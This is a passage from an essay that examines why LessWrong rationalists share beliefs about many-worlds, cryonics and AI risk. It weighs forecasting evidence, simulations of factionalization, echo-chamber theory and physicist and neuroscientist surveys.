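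Other recent work is more cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that outstanding ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to others, though it makes this point in surveying earlier research and does not test it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes an attempt to identify good forecasters from their written reasoning. Measures of reasoning quality from one tournament also worked in a second with different people and questions, but their correlation with forecast accuracy there was only 0.16. For human readers' judgments, the correlation was 0.19 in the second tournament and 0.07 in the first. Written reasoning therefore seems to give some indication of accuracy across different settings, but only a weak one, and readers who think they can recognise a sound thinker from his prose are probably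 overconfident.

All these forecasts concern events that happen within a few years, so people can learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets such feedback about zombies or human extinction. The nearest thing to a test for long-range risks is a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compared people's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of the danger by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

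This result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly everyone in the tournament was a good forecaster. A sample of the educated public did far worse than the typical participant, and a link between accuracy and views on extinction is hard to detect among people of similar ability. Still, short-term records so far don't help an outsider decide which of two capable forecasters to believe about extinction.

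A survey of experts on digital minds (computer systems that might have experiences) had a similar result. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) scored the experts on how well they guessed one another's answers to two questions. Guessing what a crowd will forecast is almost as good a sign of skill as being right, according to a newsletter post about Himmelstein's test, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The better guessers expected digital minds to multiply faster once they existed, but their beliefs on most other questions were no different from those of the other experts. The researchers add that good guessers may simply have known who else was taking part.

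### The trouble with anchors

Even if good judgment on one question carried over perfectly to others, the test would work only if its anchor beliefs were right. Physicists still dispute whether many-worlds is true, and the median LessWrong user gives it only a 50% chance. On that estimate, a test that uses many-worlds as an anchor is as likely to favor people who are wrong about it as people who are right. Someone who already shares Yudkowsky's views on God, physics and consciousness can use his test to find other good judges, but for anyone else it measures agreement with Yudkowsky.

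A reader raised a version of this objection when the essay came out. He asked how many-worlds could be a certainty for him when he could not follow the mathematics of quantum mechanics and saw that physicists disagreed. One reply was that the answer only has to be certain "in reality, not in the mind". The people taking the test don't need to find it obvious, and they may reach it by doing the mathematics or by trusting the right physicists. This is a fair defence of hard questions, but the person marking the test still needs to know the right answer.

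Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had weakened his test by publishing it, because anyone who wants to look like a good reasoner now knows which opinions to profess. Someone replied that you obviously wouldn't poll LessWrong readers with those questions, and a third person asked whether he was keeping others in reserve. Secret anchors would be harder to fake, but the people whose judgment is in question here are LessWrong readers, who have had the published answers since 2009.

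Luck can also make people seem to have good judgment. If 1,000 people each hold five unpopular beliefs chosen at random, and one such belief in ten is true, about 80 of them will be right at least twice and eight or nine at least three times. Those people will seem to have unusual foresight, but their next belief chosen this way will still have a one in ten chance of being true.

A person can also be right for worse reasons than someone who was wrong. Ancient Greek thinkers supposed that a great southern continent existed, partly on grounds of symmetry. In 1814, after decades of voyages had failed to find one, the navigator Matthew Flinders wrote that he saw no probability of another large land further south. Antarctica does exist, so scoring people on this question alone would favor the Greeks, even though anyone choosing a navigator should have preferred Flinders.

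Suppose, though, that an anchor is sound and that being right about it has a correlation of 0.13 with being right about some other yes-or-no question. (This is as large as any of Alexander's links with opinions.) If half the people asked are right about each, then 56.5% of those who got the anchor right will also be right about the other question, compared with 43.5% of those who got it wrong. The likelihood ratio for an opinion from someone in the first group is therefore

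56.5 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 1.3

If you give a claim a 50% chance of being true, you should raise that to 56.5% on learning that such a person believes it. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological catastrophes who has argued for a strong form of epistemic modesty, puts the chance that cold fusion has ever occurred at about one in 100,000. The same evidence, a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise this only to about one in 77,000. Agreement among many good judges could raise it much more, but only if they had formed their views independently.

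### People who get there alone

One way around that last difficulty is to look for people who had nobody to copy. In *Look for Lone Correct Contrarians*, the LessWrong user Gram_Stone (2016) describes finding an Amazon book review, while searching for books on gardening, by someone who seemed unusually good at reaching conclusions that were not obvious. The reviewer had done the same in other reviews over more than ten years, defending nuclear power as safer than people imagine, taking evolutionary psychology seriously and pointing out when other people were arguing over labels. Gram_Stone wanted to bring more such people into the community and wrote to the reviewer.

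In the comments, Gram_Stone set out the principle behind this, which is that a true belief is stronger evidence of good judgment the less likely someone is to have reached it by conforming. By this standard, atheism used to be a good test but no longer is, because too many people now grow up among atheists. That removes one of Yudkowsky's three anchors. Many-worlds is a poor test for anyone who reads LessWrong, where half the people around them may believe it.

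The principle seems right to me only as far as independence goes, and independence is hard to establish even in Gram_Stone's own example.

The reviewer replied, and turned out to already own the book edition of the Sequences on a friend's recommendation. The older reviews may still have been the reviewer's own work, but nobody could have known about the friend from reading them. Gram_Stone also used views Gram_Stone already held as the answer key for judging the reviewer correct, which is as much of a problem here as it was for Yudkowsky.

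Applied to the rationalists, the principle gives the most weight to the earliest believers. Someone who worried about AI in 2000, before there was a community to join, could not have gotten the idea from LessWrong.

### The record of admired contrarians

Lewis doubts that even the best contrarians deserve to be believed. He thinks those with a reputation for success resemble venture capitalists, because their bold guesses come true more often than chance would explain but most still fail. He sees little evidence that they can predict which of their disputes with experts they will win. Some who seem successful may also just have been lucky.

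A contrarian can be good at identifying true fringe claims even if most of the ones she supports are false. Suppose that one fringe claim in twenty is true, but one in five is true among those she supports. The claims she supports are then four times as likely to be true as fringe claims in general, which is an impressive result, but anyone who believes all of them will still be wrong about 80% of them.

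Lewis is also sceptical that so many fields could be failing at once. He accepts that experts can have bad incentives, but argues that this alone doesn't make an amateur's judgment better than theirs. Drug companies, for example, want trials that favour their products, but such trials are easier to get when the drug works. Even a biased field usually leans towards the truth, and its members know far more than their critics. A critic has to show that he is less biased and that this makes up for what he doesn't know. Lewis thinks a critic should start to worry if his explanations leave him with no equals in physics, philosophy and nutrition. Many-worlds and zombies, two of Yudkowsky's three anchors, are on Lewis's list of subjects where he finds rationalists and effective altruists overconfident and poorly informed.

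He also reverses the correct contrarian cluster argument. If specialists in several fields each report that the community's work in their field is elementary or mistaken, the most likely explanation is something the community has in common. Poor work in three subjects would then be a reason to expect poor work in a fourth.

*Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a post by a blogger who used to find such views persuasive, gives a similar personal history. Its examples are Yudkowsky on dieting, Hanson on the uselessness of much medicine, the economist Bryan Caplan on education and mental illness, and the writer Alexey Guzey on sleep. Each time the blogger studied the opposing case in depth, he stopped finding the contrarian one convincing. He once thought Covid was twice as likely as not to have come from a laboratory, but changed his mind after reading the long debates on the subject. He argues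 that attacks on things everyone values are fun to read, while the replies tend to be dull literature reviews that few people open. As a result, he says, blog readers never encounter the specialists who are as clever as the contrarians and have spent years on the question.

This is one blogger's tally, and his readers disputed parts of it. Several said Hanson's position on medicine was milder than the one the blogger rejected. Another pointed out that the sample is biased, because when contrarians are right and persuade others, their views soon stop being contrarian. For example, hardly anyone now objects to the claim that small psychology studies are unreliable, so it no longer counts as a success for the people who made it early.

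One commenter agreed that contrarians in these circles are wrong more often than academics, but thought them worth hearing because they had been right about AI, cryptocurrency and Covid, where being right mattered a great deal. Someone replied that contrarianism had not led people to the right answers in those cases. The reply may be correct, but the commenter's point about stakes still holds. Being right about a few important things can outweigh many errors, just as a venture capitalist can lose money on eight companies out of ten and still get rich from the other two.

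Investigating ten unlikely claims can be worthwhile even if only two turn out to be true, but believing all ten is different, because the two true beliefs don't make the eight false ones harmless. If a claim has a one in five chance of being true, and knowing that it is true would be worth a year's work, it makes sense to spend a week looking into it even though the search will probably lead nowhere. Lewis accepts this, and advises a successful contrarian to investigate the long shots further but side with the consensus in the meantime, which is close to what Yudkowsky said he would do about cold fusion.

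## Could the beliefs have spread together for reasons unrelated to their truth?

The beliefs could have spread together because members took them from one author, because the forum attracted people who already liked such ideas, or because members listen mainly to people who agree with them. None of this would make the beliefs false. But if a thousand people accept many-worlds because they read the same essay, their number adds almost nothing to the essay's case for it. A more innocent explanation is that several of the beliefs may follow from the same few premises.

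### One author and many readers

Yudkowsky argues for most of these beliefs in the Sequences. Someone who read an essay a day and came to trust him could easily have accepted them all.

If so, the beliefs are more likely to be all true or all false. Suppose readers can't tell whether an author is a good judge of disputed questions, who gets 80% of them right, or a bad one, who gets 20% right, and both are equally likely. They take three beliefs from him. The chance that all three are true is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³:

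(0.512 + 0.008) ÷ 2 = 0.26

The chance that all three are false is also 26%. If the readers had taken each belief from a different author of the same uncertain quality, each belief would still have an even chance of being true, but the chance that all three were true would be only 12.5%, as would the chance that all three were false. Relying on one author therefore about doubles the chance of being either right about all three or wrong about all three.

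An outsider who learned whether one of the beliefs was true would also learn something about the others. In this example, proof of many-worlds would raise the chance that the next belief is true from 50% to 68%, and a refutation would lower it to 32%. This assumes that good judgment carries over fully from one subject to another, so the real effect is probably much smaller.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. Yudkowsky has ridiculed biologists who expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding so that their prey would not run out. He wrote that when Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith retells this in *Deep atheism and AI risk* but adds that he doesn't see the result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. Few blog readers check cited papers, so people who repeat the story probably got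 it from Yudkowsky, and many people repeating it is no better evidence than one person doing so.

Gregory Lewis thinks this sort of deference is common. He says rationalists and effective altruists tell one another to trust their own reasoning over that of experts, then adopt the opinions of a few admired figures. Such a group loses the accuracy of an expert consensus without gaining the variety of independent thinkers. Lewis would worry less if the community's members were overconfident eccentrics debating their own pet theories, because that might at least produce new ideas.

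The survey data support a milder version of this charge. In 2014 the correlation between belief in many-worlds and approval of MIRI's mission was 0.26. Suppose a fifth of respondents copied Yudkowsky on both, while the rest made up their own minds and had a 40% chance of accepting each, independently. Then 52% of all respondents would accept many-worlds, 52% would approve of the mission, and 32.8% would do both. The correlation would be

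(0.328 − 0.52²) ÷ (0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 0.23

which is close to the real figure. If half of them copied him and the rest had only a 10% chance of accepting each, the correlation would be above 0.8. This is rough, since the real respondents gave probabilities and ratings, and many may have borrowed one opinion without the other. But it suggests that people who swallow the whole package are a minority on the forum.

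### Who joins and who stays

Perhaps the essays persuaded hardly anyone, and the forum instead attracted people who already enjoyed strange ideas, while those who found them silly soon left.

Members may also have had similar experiences before they joined. According to Carlsmith, many early rationalists grew up when Richard Dawkins was the leading public atheist, and learned some of their main lessons from disagreeing with religious people, often including their parents and their own childhood selves. Yudkowsky, whose parents were Orthodox Jews, has written that rejecting their religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him, and that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until they lose that trust. A teenager who decides that nearly every adult he knows is wrong about God may later find it easy to believe that most physicists are wrong about quantum mechanics.

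Selection explains the difference between regulars and casual readers as well as persuasion does. Readers who already agree with Yudkowsky are more likely to finish the Sequences, stay for years and collect upvotes. In a survey, they look the same as readers whom the essays persuaded.

How people join also affects which beliefs are correlated within the group. Suppose that one person in ten is interested in AI risk and one in ten, independently, in cryonics, and that people join if they have at least one of these interests. Of every hundred people, one has both interests, nine care only about AI risk and nine care only about cryonics, so nineteen join. Only one of the ten members interested in cryonics is also interested in AI risk, while all nine other members are. The two interests are therefore negatively correlated within the group, although they are unrelated in the population. The real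 correlations on LessWrong are positive, so members can't simply be a mixture of people who each came for a single topic. A general taste for strange ideas, stronger in some members than in others, would better explain the positive correlations.

Selection also affects which critics the community hears from. People who reject a view are less likely to think it worth arguing against if it is fringe than if it is mainstream. A physicist who thinks many-worlds is nonsense has little reason to explain this to LessWrong. Members would therefore meet few good opponents whether their beliefs were right or wrong, and shouldn't take the lack of them as support.

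### Mistrust of people who disagree

Beliefs can also cluster in a group without a leader or a shared temperament. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) showed this in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* with a computer simulation of agents whose only goal was to find the truth.

Each agent faces two unrelated problems, each like a choice between a familiar slot machine and a new one. The agents know that the familiar machine pays out half the time. They also know that the new one pays out either slightly more or slightly less often, but not which. In fact, it is better. They begin with random levels of confidence in the new machine. In every round, they play the machine they currently prefer, a fixed number of times, and then see everyone's results. Agents who prefer the familiar machine learn nothing from their own play, because they already know its odds, so they can discover their mistake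 only from the results of agents who disagree with them.

If all the agents trusted one another's results completely and applied Bayes's theorem, they would end up in agreement, although sometimes on the wrong answer. Weatherall and O'Connor instead made them doubt results from people with different beliefs. An agent who hears of a result weighs two possibilities, that it really happened and that it didn't:

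new confidence = (confidence if it happened × trust) + (confidence if it didn't × (1 − trust))

This is Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayesian updating for uncertain evidence. Trust is the probability that the reported result really happened, and it depends on how far apart the two agents are:

trust = 1 − d × m × (1 − p), or zero if that is negative

Here *p* is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing of it, *m* is the general strength of mistrust, and *d* is the distance between the two agents' beliefs. This distance is measured in a straight line on a graph with one problem on each axis, so it depends on their beliefs about both problems.

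Suppose *m* is 2, *p* is 0.75, and two agents are 0.3 apart on the problem they are discussing. If only that problem mattered, trust would be 1 − 0.3 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.85. This is more than 0.75, so the listener would learn something from the report. If they are also 0.4 apart on the unrelated problem, the distance between them is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and trust falls to exactly 0.75. The listener then thinks the result no more likely than before and learns nothing. If they were any further apart, the report would move the listener's opinion in the wrong direction. Weatherall and O'Connor also tried a version in which agents ignore such reports.

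They ran the simulation 1,024 times for each combination of settings. In some runs, half the agents started out certain of one answer to one problem and half were certain of the opposite answer. When these agents then disagreed about the new problem, they tended to divide into the same two groups. Agents who started with random opinions on both problems also formed camps whose members shared the same pair of beliefs. The correlation between beliefs was always higher than in comparison runs where agents judged one another on each problem separately. It weakened when mistrust was very strong, because the agents then split into four camps, one for each combination of answers. The pattern was the same with three problems but generally less pronounced.

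Greater mistrust also left the agents with fewer true beliefs. The exception was very low levels of mistrust, which helped slightly, apparently because slower learning kept the agents from settling on an answer too soon. Which camp ended up with which belief varied from run to run. So a group can share a set of opinions that are connected only because the same people came to hold them.

Yudkowsky's anchor questions work much like the trust rule in this simulation, since how far to trust people on one subject depends on their answers on another. Weatherall and O'Connor consider this habit defensible in an individual, because someone who seems wrong about many other things looks like an unreliable source. The habit does harm when everyone follows it and the people they ignore have good evidence. Real people may also take it too far. In an experiment Weatherall and O'Connor mention, people were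 less willing to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they thought that person's politics differed from their own.

Still, mistrust is probably not the main reason the rationalists' beliefs go together. Regulars on LessWrong are more likely than casual readers to accept the expert view of global warming, which is odd if they have learned to distrust outsiders in general. The simulated agents also learn from repeated trials, and no such trials exist for many-worlds or zombies. Weatherall and O'Connor offer their work only as a demonstration of how such factions could arise. They add that a group might grow closer together if people instead trusted anyone who shared at least one of their beliefs. Mistrust seems to better explain why members keep these beliefs once they hold them, since they can dismiss a critic of one belief for rejecting the others.

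### When only experts can recognise experts

The lack of trials causes a further problem. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people judge experts in subjects they don't understand. You can judge a mechanic by whether your car starts. You can judge particle physicists indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on their work and you can see that reactors run. A cognitive island is a subject that has no such test and no link to another subject that has one, so only someone who already knows the subject can tell who else knows it. Nguyen suggests morality and art as examples, and perhaps philosophy.

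On an island, people have to choose their advisers with the same judgment that they want the advisers to correct. Nguyen describes what he calls a runaway echo chamber, which threatens under three conditions:

- You rely on other experts to check your beliefs.
- You use your own beliefs and abilities to decide who the experts are.
- Nothing independent of those abilities would reveal a mistake.

Even when everyone involved is diligent and honest, people who start with fairly good judgment pick good advisers and improve, while those who start with bad judgment pick bad advisers and get worse. The second group may feel that they are learning just as much.

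In one of Nguyen's examples, a friend shares your moral intuitions and keeps explaining them better than you can. You reasonably conclude that she understands morality more deeply than you do, and begin to rely on her. Many atheists must have come to trust Yudkowsky in a similar way. A reader who already rejected religion might have found a clearer account of why he was right in the Sequences, and then trusted Yudkowsky about quantum mechanics. This is a sensible way to choose a teacher, but it wouldn't reveal an error that he and the teacher shared.

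The beliefs in the package differ in how easily evidence could show them to be wrong. Researchers can test claims about diet in trials. Nobody can yet test whether a frozen person can be revived, though biologists can examine how well freezing preserves tissue. Anyone can see what current AI systems are able to do, but not whether a more capable one would try to take control. Claims about philosophical zombies are almost impossible to test. Many-worlds is nearly as hard to test, because working reactors show that physicists can calculate correctly but not which interpretation of the calculations is true. Yudkowsky used these last two beliefs as anchors, although a mistaken community would find it especially hard to notice its mistake on either question.

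In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), Nguyen distinguishes bubbles, where people haven't heard outside voices, from echo chambers, where people have learned to distrust them. Someone who knows only Yudkowsky's account of quantum mechanics is in a bubble, and a good textbook might get him out. But if he has also been taught that physicists assume collapse out of habit, he can explain away the textbook, and is closer to an echo chamber.

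### Does agreement across unrelated questions show bias?

Political opinions also cluster, and more tightly than the rationalists' beliefs. *What are the chances you're right about everything?* (Joshi, 2020) argues that this should make committed American partisans less sure of themselves, since many of the questions that divide the parties have little to do with one another. It cites a survey of 406 people on nine issues, including abortion, carbon taxes and gun control. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that police target African Americans unfairly. A single, roughly left-to-right scale accounted for 44% of the variation in all the answers.

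Joshi argues that on a hard physics quiz, physicists' answers would cluster because they know the subject, while everyone else's would be scattered. Political opinions, however, form two clusters. If one side is right about everything in dispute, the other must be consistently wrong. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain that, because someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right. Joshi finds it hard to think of a plausible psychological reason why people would be drawn to the wrong answer on many unrelated subjects. He thinks it more likely that people on both sides have seen a biased sample of the evidence, or have let something other than evidence shape their views.

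His argument doesn't carry over directly to the rationalists, because they have no organised opponents who hold the reverse package of beliefs: that the wavefunction collapses, that burial is better than cryonics, that zombies are possible and that AI is safe. Most outsiders have no opinion on at least some of these questions, which makes them more like the people who guess at the quiz. A rationalist can therefore think that his community is right without supposing that everyone else is drawn to falsehood. But agreement within a single cluster doesn't prove knowledge, since people who all read the same astrologer would also give matching answers to a quiz.

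Outsiders do lean in one direction on some of these questions. Most dismiss cryonics, for example. Joshi allows that people can be wrong about many things at once if they share a basic error, just as an engineer with the wrong figure for the Moon's gravity will miscalculate every part of a landing that depends on it. If most people reject whatever sounds strange, that could be their basic error, but a fondness for whatever sounds strange would mislead rationalists just as thoroughly.

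To decide between these, you would need to know how strange the truth tends to be. Joshi faces the same difficulty with evidence that conservatives react more strongly to threats than liberals do. Whether they overreact depends on how dangerous the world is, so the psychological difference alone doesn't show who is mistaken.

In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden disagrees with Joshi even about politics. He imagines a large population in which some people think for themselves and others copy an opinion leader. If the independent thinkers each have a 60% chance of being right about each of ten unrelated questions, only 0.6% will be right about all ten (0.6¹⁰), but every other set of answers will be rarer. For instance, only 0.4% will be wrong about the first question and right about the other nine. So the independent thinkers cluster around the truth, and the followers cluster around their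 leaders' opinions.

Now suppose there are two clusters and you are at the centre of one, but don't know which kind it is. Your chance of being right about everything rises from 0.6% to about 50%, but your chance of being right on any single question that divides the clusters falls from 60% to about 50%. Hedden concludes that clustering gives you more reason to think you are right about everything, though it also makes it more likely that you followed someone. As in the example of readers who rely on one author, the beliefs become more likely to be true together or false together.

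This supports the rationalists less than it may seem to, because Hedden assumes that independent thinkers do better than chance on every question. If they had only a 40% chance of being right about each, the most common set of answers would be the one that is wrong on every question. Nobody has shown that people who think for themselves do better than chance on philosophical zombies or the many-worlds interpretation. Members may also know which kind of cluster they are in. Hedden says that in his model, anyone who remembers taking their beliefs from a leader has decisive evidence of being in a follower cluster.

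### Shared premises

Joshi exempts people whose opinions might plausibly follow from a core principle, such as libertarians and Marxists. Rationalists can fairly claim part of this exemption. If physicalism is true, then preserving a brain might preserve a person, a machine could in principle think, and zombies are impossible. People who trust formal argument on questions that experiments don't settle will find strong Bayesianism and the case for many-worlds more attractive, and will be more willing to worry about an AI catastrophe that has no precedent. People who act on small probabilities may pay for cryonics even though they expect it to fail, and may want to prevent a catastrophe they consider unlikely.

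These premises make the beliefs easier to accept but don't settle any of them. A physicalist can still reject cryonics because he thinks freezing destroys the structures that matter. Joshi makes a similar point about the principle that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Someone who holds this principle can support or oppose a minimum wage, depending on whether he thinks it puts poor people out of work. Physicalism is also far more common than belief in cryonics, so it can't be enough to make most people believe in cryonics.

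Carlsmith describes an attitude he calls deep atheism, which links disbelief in God with fear of AI. It is a fundamental mistrust of nature and of "bare intelligence". Like any atheist, a deep atheist doesn't believe in a good God, but he also doesn't expect other powerful things to be good, such as evolution, institutions, his parents or a mind much cleverer than his own. He therefore sees no reason to assume that a very intelligent machine would be kind. He could come to both disbelief in God and fear of AI without copying either from anyone.

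But Carlsmith also thinks Yudkowsky conflates a rule about reasoning with a set of factual claims. The rule is to try to see the world as it is and never believe something because the alternative is too horrible. The claims are about how far particular things can be trusted, and they don't follow from the rule. Someone who follows it perfectly could examine the evidence and find that his parents are sane, his civilisation is competent and he is in little danger. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky often treats people who disagree with him about the facts as if they had broken the rule. Someone who learned deep atheism from Yudkowsky might then wrongly conclude that clear thinking requires a pessimistic forecast about AI.

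People can pick up premises from one another, as well as conclusions. Carlsmith remembers his first rationalist winter solstice, just after Donald Trump's election in 2016, where the speakers' message was "it might not be OK; we don't know". He was grateful for their honesty. People at an event like this can also all learn the same attitude to danger. Finding that people share premises therefore doesn't rule out a common source, because the premises may have come from it too. Joshi accepts that the problem shrinks as the number of separate premises falls.

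A premise that supports several beliefs can also mislead people about all of them. If formal argument is a poor guide where nobody can run an experiment, rationalists may be overconfident about both many-worlds and AI, even if each of them worked through the arguments independently.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about things that researchers could check.

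| Explanation | What you would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Common source | Members changed their minds after reading the Sequences, and repeat mistakes found there |
| Selection | Members held the beliefs before they arrived, and doubters left sooner |
| Mistrust | The same argument persuades members less when it seems to come from someone who rejects their other beliefs |
| Shared premises | People with the same premises reach the same beliefs without contact with the community |

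Shared mistakes would be especially useful evidence of copying, because people who make the same peculiar error probably didn't reach it separately, while those who share a correct answer may have. A survey could look for such mistakes by asking members what happened to Wade's beetles. It could also ask for two probabilities for each belief, as Lewis recommends, one based only on members' own view of the arguments and the other also taking into account what other people think. If confidence in many-worlds were much higher in the second answer, members would be relying on one another's opinions.

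Hedden suggests looking at how many people in a cluster share exactly the same opinions and how many differ slightly. If people copy a leader on everything, many will hold exactly the leader's opinions and few will hold almost the same set. If they think independently, many will differ from the typical view on only one or two questions, and the numbers will fall gradually as the differences increase. The two patterns are harder to tell apart if followers copy most of a leader's opinions but not all. LessWrong seems closer to the gradual pattern, since many members accept one of the beliefs and doubt another, but this may only mean that they copy selectively.

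On present evidence, a common source and selection probably explain much of why members share these beliefs. Both are consistent with the gap between regulars and casual readers, and neither depends on members distrusting outsiders on every subject. The surveys can't show how much each contributes because they don't record what members believed earlier.

Robin Hanson shares premises with Yudkowsky but was never his follower, so his views give some idea of which beliefs those premises lead to. He agrees with Yudkowsky about cryonics but not about how quickly an AI could improve itself, which is an important part of Yudkowsky's reason for alarm. But Hanson is only one person, and he is hardly an independent case because he wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky.

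## How have the beliefs other than AI risk stood up?

Most of these beliefs have not been tested in a way that could show whether they are true. The exception is the claim about diet, and its central part did badly in trials.

Scoring a belief also requires knowing what its holder said. In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist called LessWrong "against scientific rationality", based mostly on Yudkowsky's opinions. Hallquist was close to the community himself, having signed up for cryonics and given money to reduce AI risk. In his reply, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, Scott Alexander agreed that Yudkowsky is often overconfident but argued that Hallquist had misreported several of Yudkowsky's views.

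### Many-worlds

In an online exchange with Nick Beckstead, Yudkowsky put the chance that there is only one world at less than 1%. Beckstead, who had taken courses on quantum mechanics and read Yudkowsky's essays, gave the many-worlds interpretation a probability between 50% and 85%. He had raised his estimate partly because people who impressed him believed it, and he admitted that those people shared his biases.

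Hallquist considered the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics a reasonable position but complained that Yudkowsky never sent readers to the physicists who reject it. Alexander showed that Yudkowsky had done so. Yudkowsky warned in his first essay on the subject that a sizable community of scientists disagrees with his approach, and in a comment he told readers to check a textbook and ask a physicist they trust.

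In the same warning, Yudkowsky wrote that realism about quantum mechanics, roughly the view that the wavefunction is real, was probably the majority view among theoretical physicists. In 2025 the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 replies, mostly from physicists. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, which reprints the results, 36% thought the wavefunction was real and 47% thought it was only a useful tool. Theorists in 2008 may have answered differently, but the survey does not support his guess.

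Only 15% of the respondents favoured many-worlds, while 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach. In an earlier poll, held in 2011 at a conference on the foundations of quantum physics, many-worlds got 18% of the vote, or six of 33 people, according to Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between*. Philosophers are about as sympathetic, with 19% favouring many-worlds and 24% undecided, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*.

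The results of such polls depend heavily on who attends. At a conference devoted to Everett's theory, 19 of 52 people chose an option that included many-worlds, and only 14 of 48 felt comfortable saying the parallel universes are as real as ours.

Yudkowsky therefore holds a respectable minority view with unusual confidence. Only 24% of *Nature*'s respondents thought their own favourite interpretation was correct, while the rest considered it merely adequate or useful. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, seems similarly confident. Alexander quotes him comparing people who doubt many-worlds to those who refused to believe that the Earth orbits the Sun.

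The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects that comparison. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, he grants that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics, provided that the theory describes the whole universe and no discovery changes it. But he calls the inference "brittle", because discovering a physical process that really collapses the wavefunction would rule out the other worlds. He can hardly imagine a comparable discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system.

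Quantum mechanics might break down where gravity matters, because physicists can combine the two only in special cases. Aaronson describes a proposed experiment that would test whether something can be in two states at once when the states have slightly different gravitational fields. If it can, the states should produce an interference pattern. He expected the pattern to appear, since quantum mechanics has passed every test for a century, but nobody had tested it under those conditions. He wouldn't give odds much more informative than 50/50 on whether quantum mechanics extends to everyday objects and the universe.

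Even this experiment might not settle the matter. The novelist Greg Egan pointed out in the comments that gravity could destroy the pattern by disturbing the apparatus, as stray air molecules do, and the equations would still hold. Aaronson answered that if nothing could ever undo the disturbance, people would no longer need parallel copies of themselves to explain what they see. If the pattern did appear, many-worlds would survive, but so would David Bohm's rival theory, in which a wave guides particles along definite paths.

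Nobody can score a belief in many-worlds without knowing whether it is true. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. A person who gives many-worlds 99% would score 0.0001 if it is true and 0.98 if it is false. The median LessWrong user, at 50%, would score 0.25 either way. If even odds are right, the confident person should expect a score of 0.49, about twice the median user's, but assuming even odds already requires an opinion about the physics.

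### Cryonics

Hallquist also wrote that Yudkowsky was sure cryonics would work. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky had divided success into at least three steps: the core technology works, the cryonics organisations survive, and humanity lasts long enough to revive anyone. Yudkowsky gave the first step 80–90%, declined to judge the second, and called the third the most likely to fail without giving a number. Alexander guessed the two missing numbers and got about 7% (90% × 75% × 10%), while Hanson's figure was 6%.

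The typical LessWrong user is about as cautious. In 2014, the median estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, even assuming that civilisation survived, was 7% among people over 26 and 12% among younger ones, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*. Hallquist was therefore wrong about the overall claim. But 80–90% for the first step is still a bold estimate, and Alexander thought it too high.

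Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists a question close to that first step. They asked how likely it was that at least some long-term memories could in theory be read from a laboratory animal's brain that had been preserved under ideal conditions, by fixing it chemically and then cooling it. The median estimate was 41%, with responses peaking near 10% and again near 75%. Specialists in the physical basis of memory gave a median of 30% and the other neuroscientists 50%, though chance could explain the gap.

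They also asked how likely it was that such a brain could in theory yield a whole brain emulation, a digital copy that behaves just like the original. The median estimate was 40%, or 62% if researchers had recorded the animal's brain activity beforehand. The typical respondent gave even odds that someone would emulate a human brain by about 2125.

Only 312 people answered, about 8% of those the researchers reached, and neuroscientists who find the idea interesting may have been more likely to reply. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports brain preservation, and McKenzie analysed LessWrong's answers on cryonics. Still, 41% is surprisingly high for an idea that many people consider absurd, though it is about half of Yudkowsky's figure.

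Nor does it mean that a cryonics patient has a 40% chance of coming back. Someone must also preserve the patient about as well as the ideal laboratory animal, keep the brain cold for perhaps a century, and be able and willing to revive its owner. If each of these had an even chance, the total would be

0.4 × 0.5³ = 5%

The even chances are only for illustration, but they show how someone could take the science seriously and still expect to stay dead.

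Researchers reported several advances in 2026, some of which concern only the brain's structure. According to Future Timeline (2026), a team associated with the company Nectome preserved whole pig brains after death, including fine detail of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. The method uses a chemical fixative that is lethal by present medical standards. To bring anyone back, future technology would have to read the preserved structure and repair or copy it.

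Other researchers omit the fixative and rely on a kind of antifreeze that lets tissue turn glassy without forming ice. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review by an advocate of chemical fixation, explains that the antifreeze draws out so much water that a brain can lose half its weight. Greg Fahy and colleagues partly reversed the shrinkage in rabbit brains, but some neurons burst when they diluted the antifreeze further.

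They also studied samples from a 73-year-old man who had died of cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died and went untreated for three hours afterwards. This is probably closer to what happens to many cryonics patients than the ideal case in the neuroscientists' survey. After four years in storage, his cells regained their general shapes when the researchers partly rehydrated them. But they examined the rehydrated tissue only with a light microscope, so they could not tell whether the connections between cells had survived.

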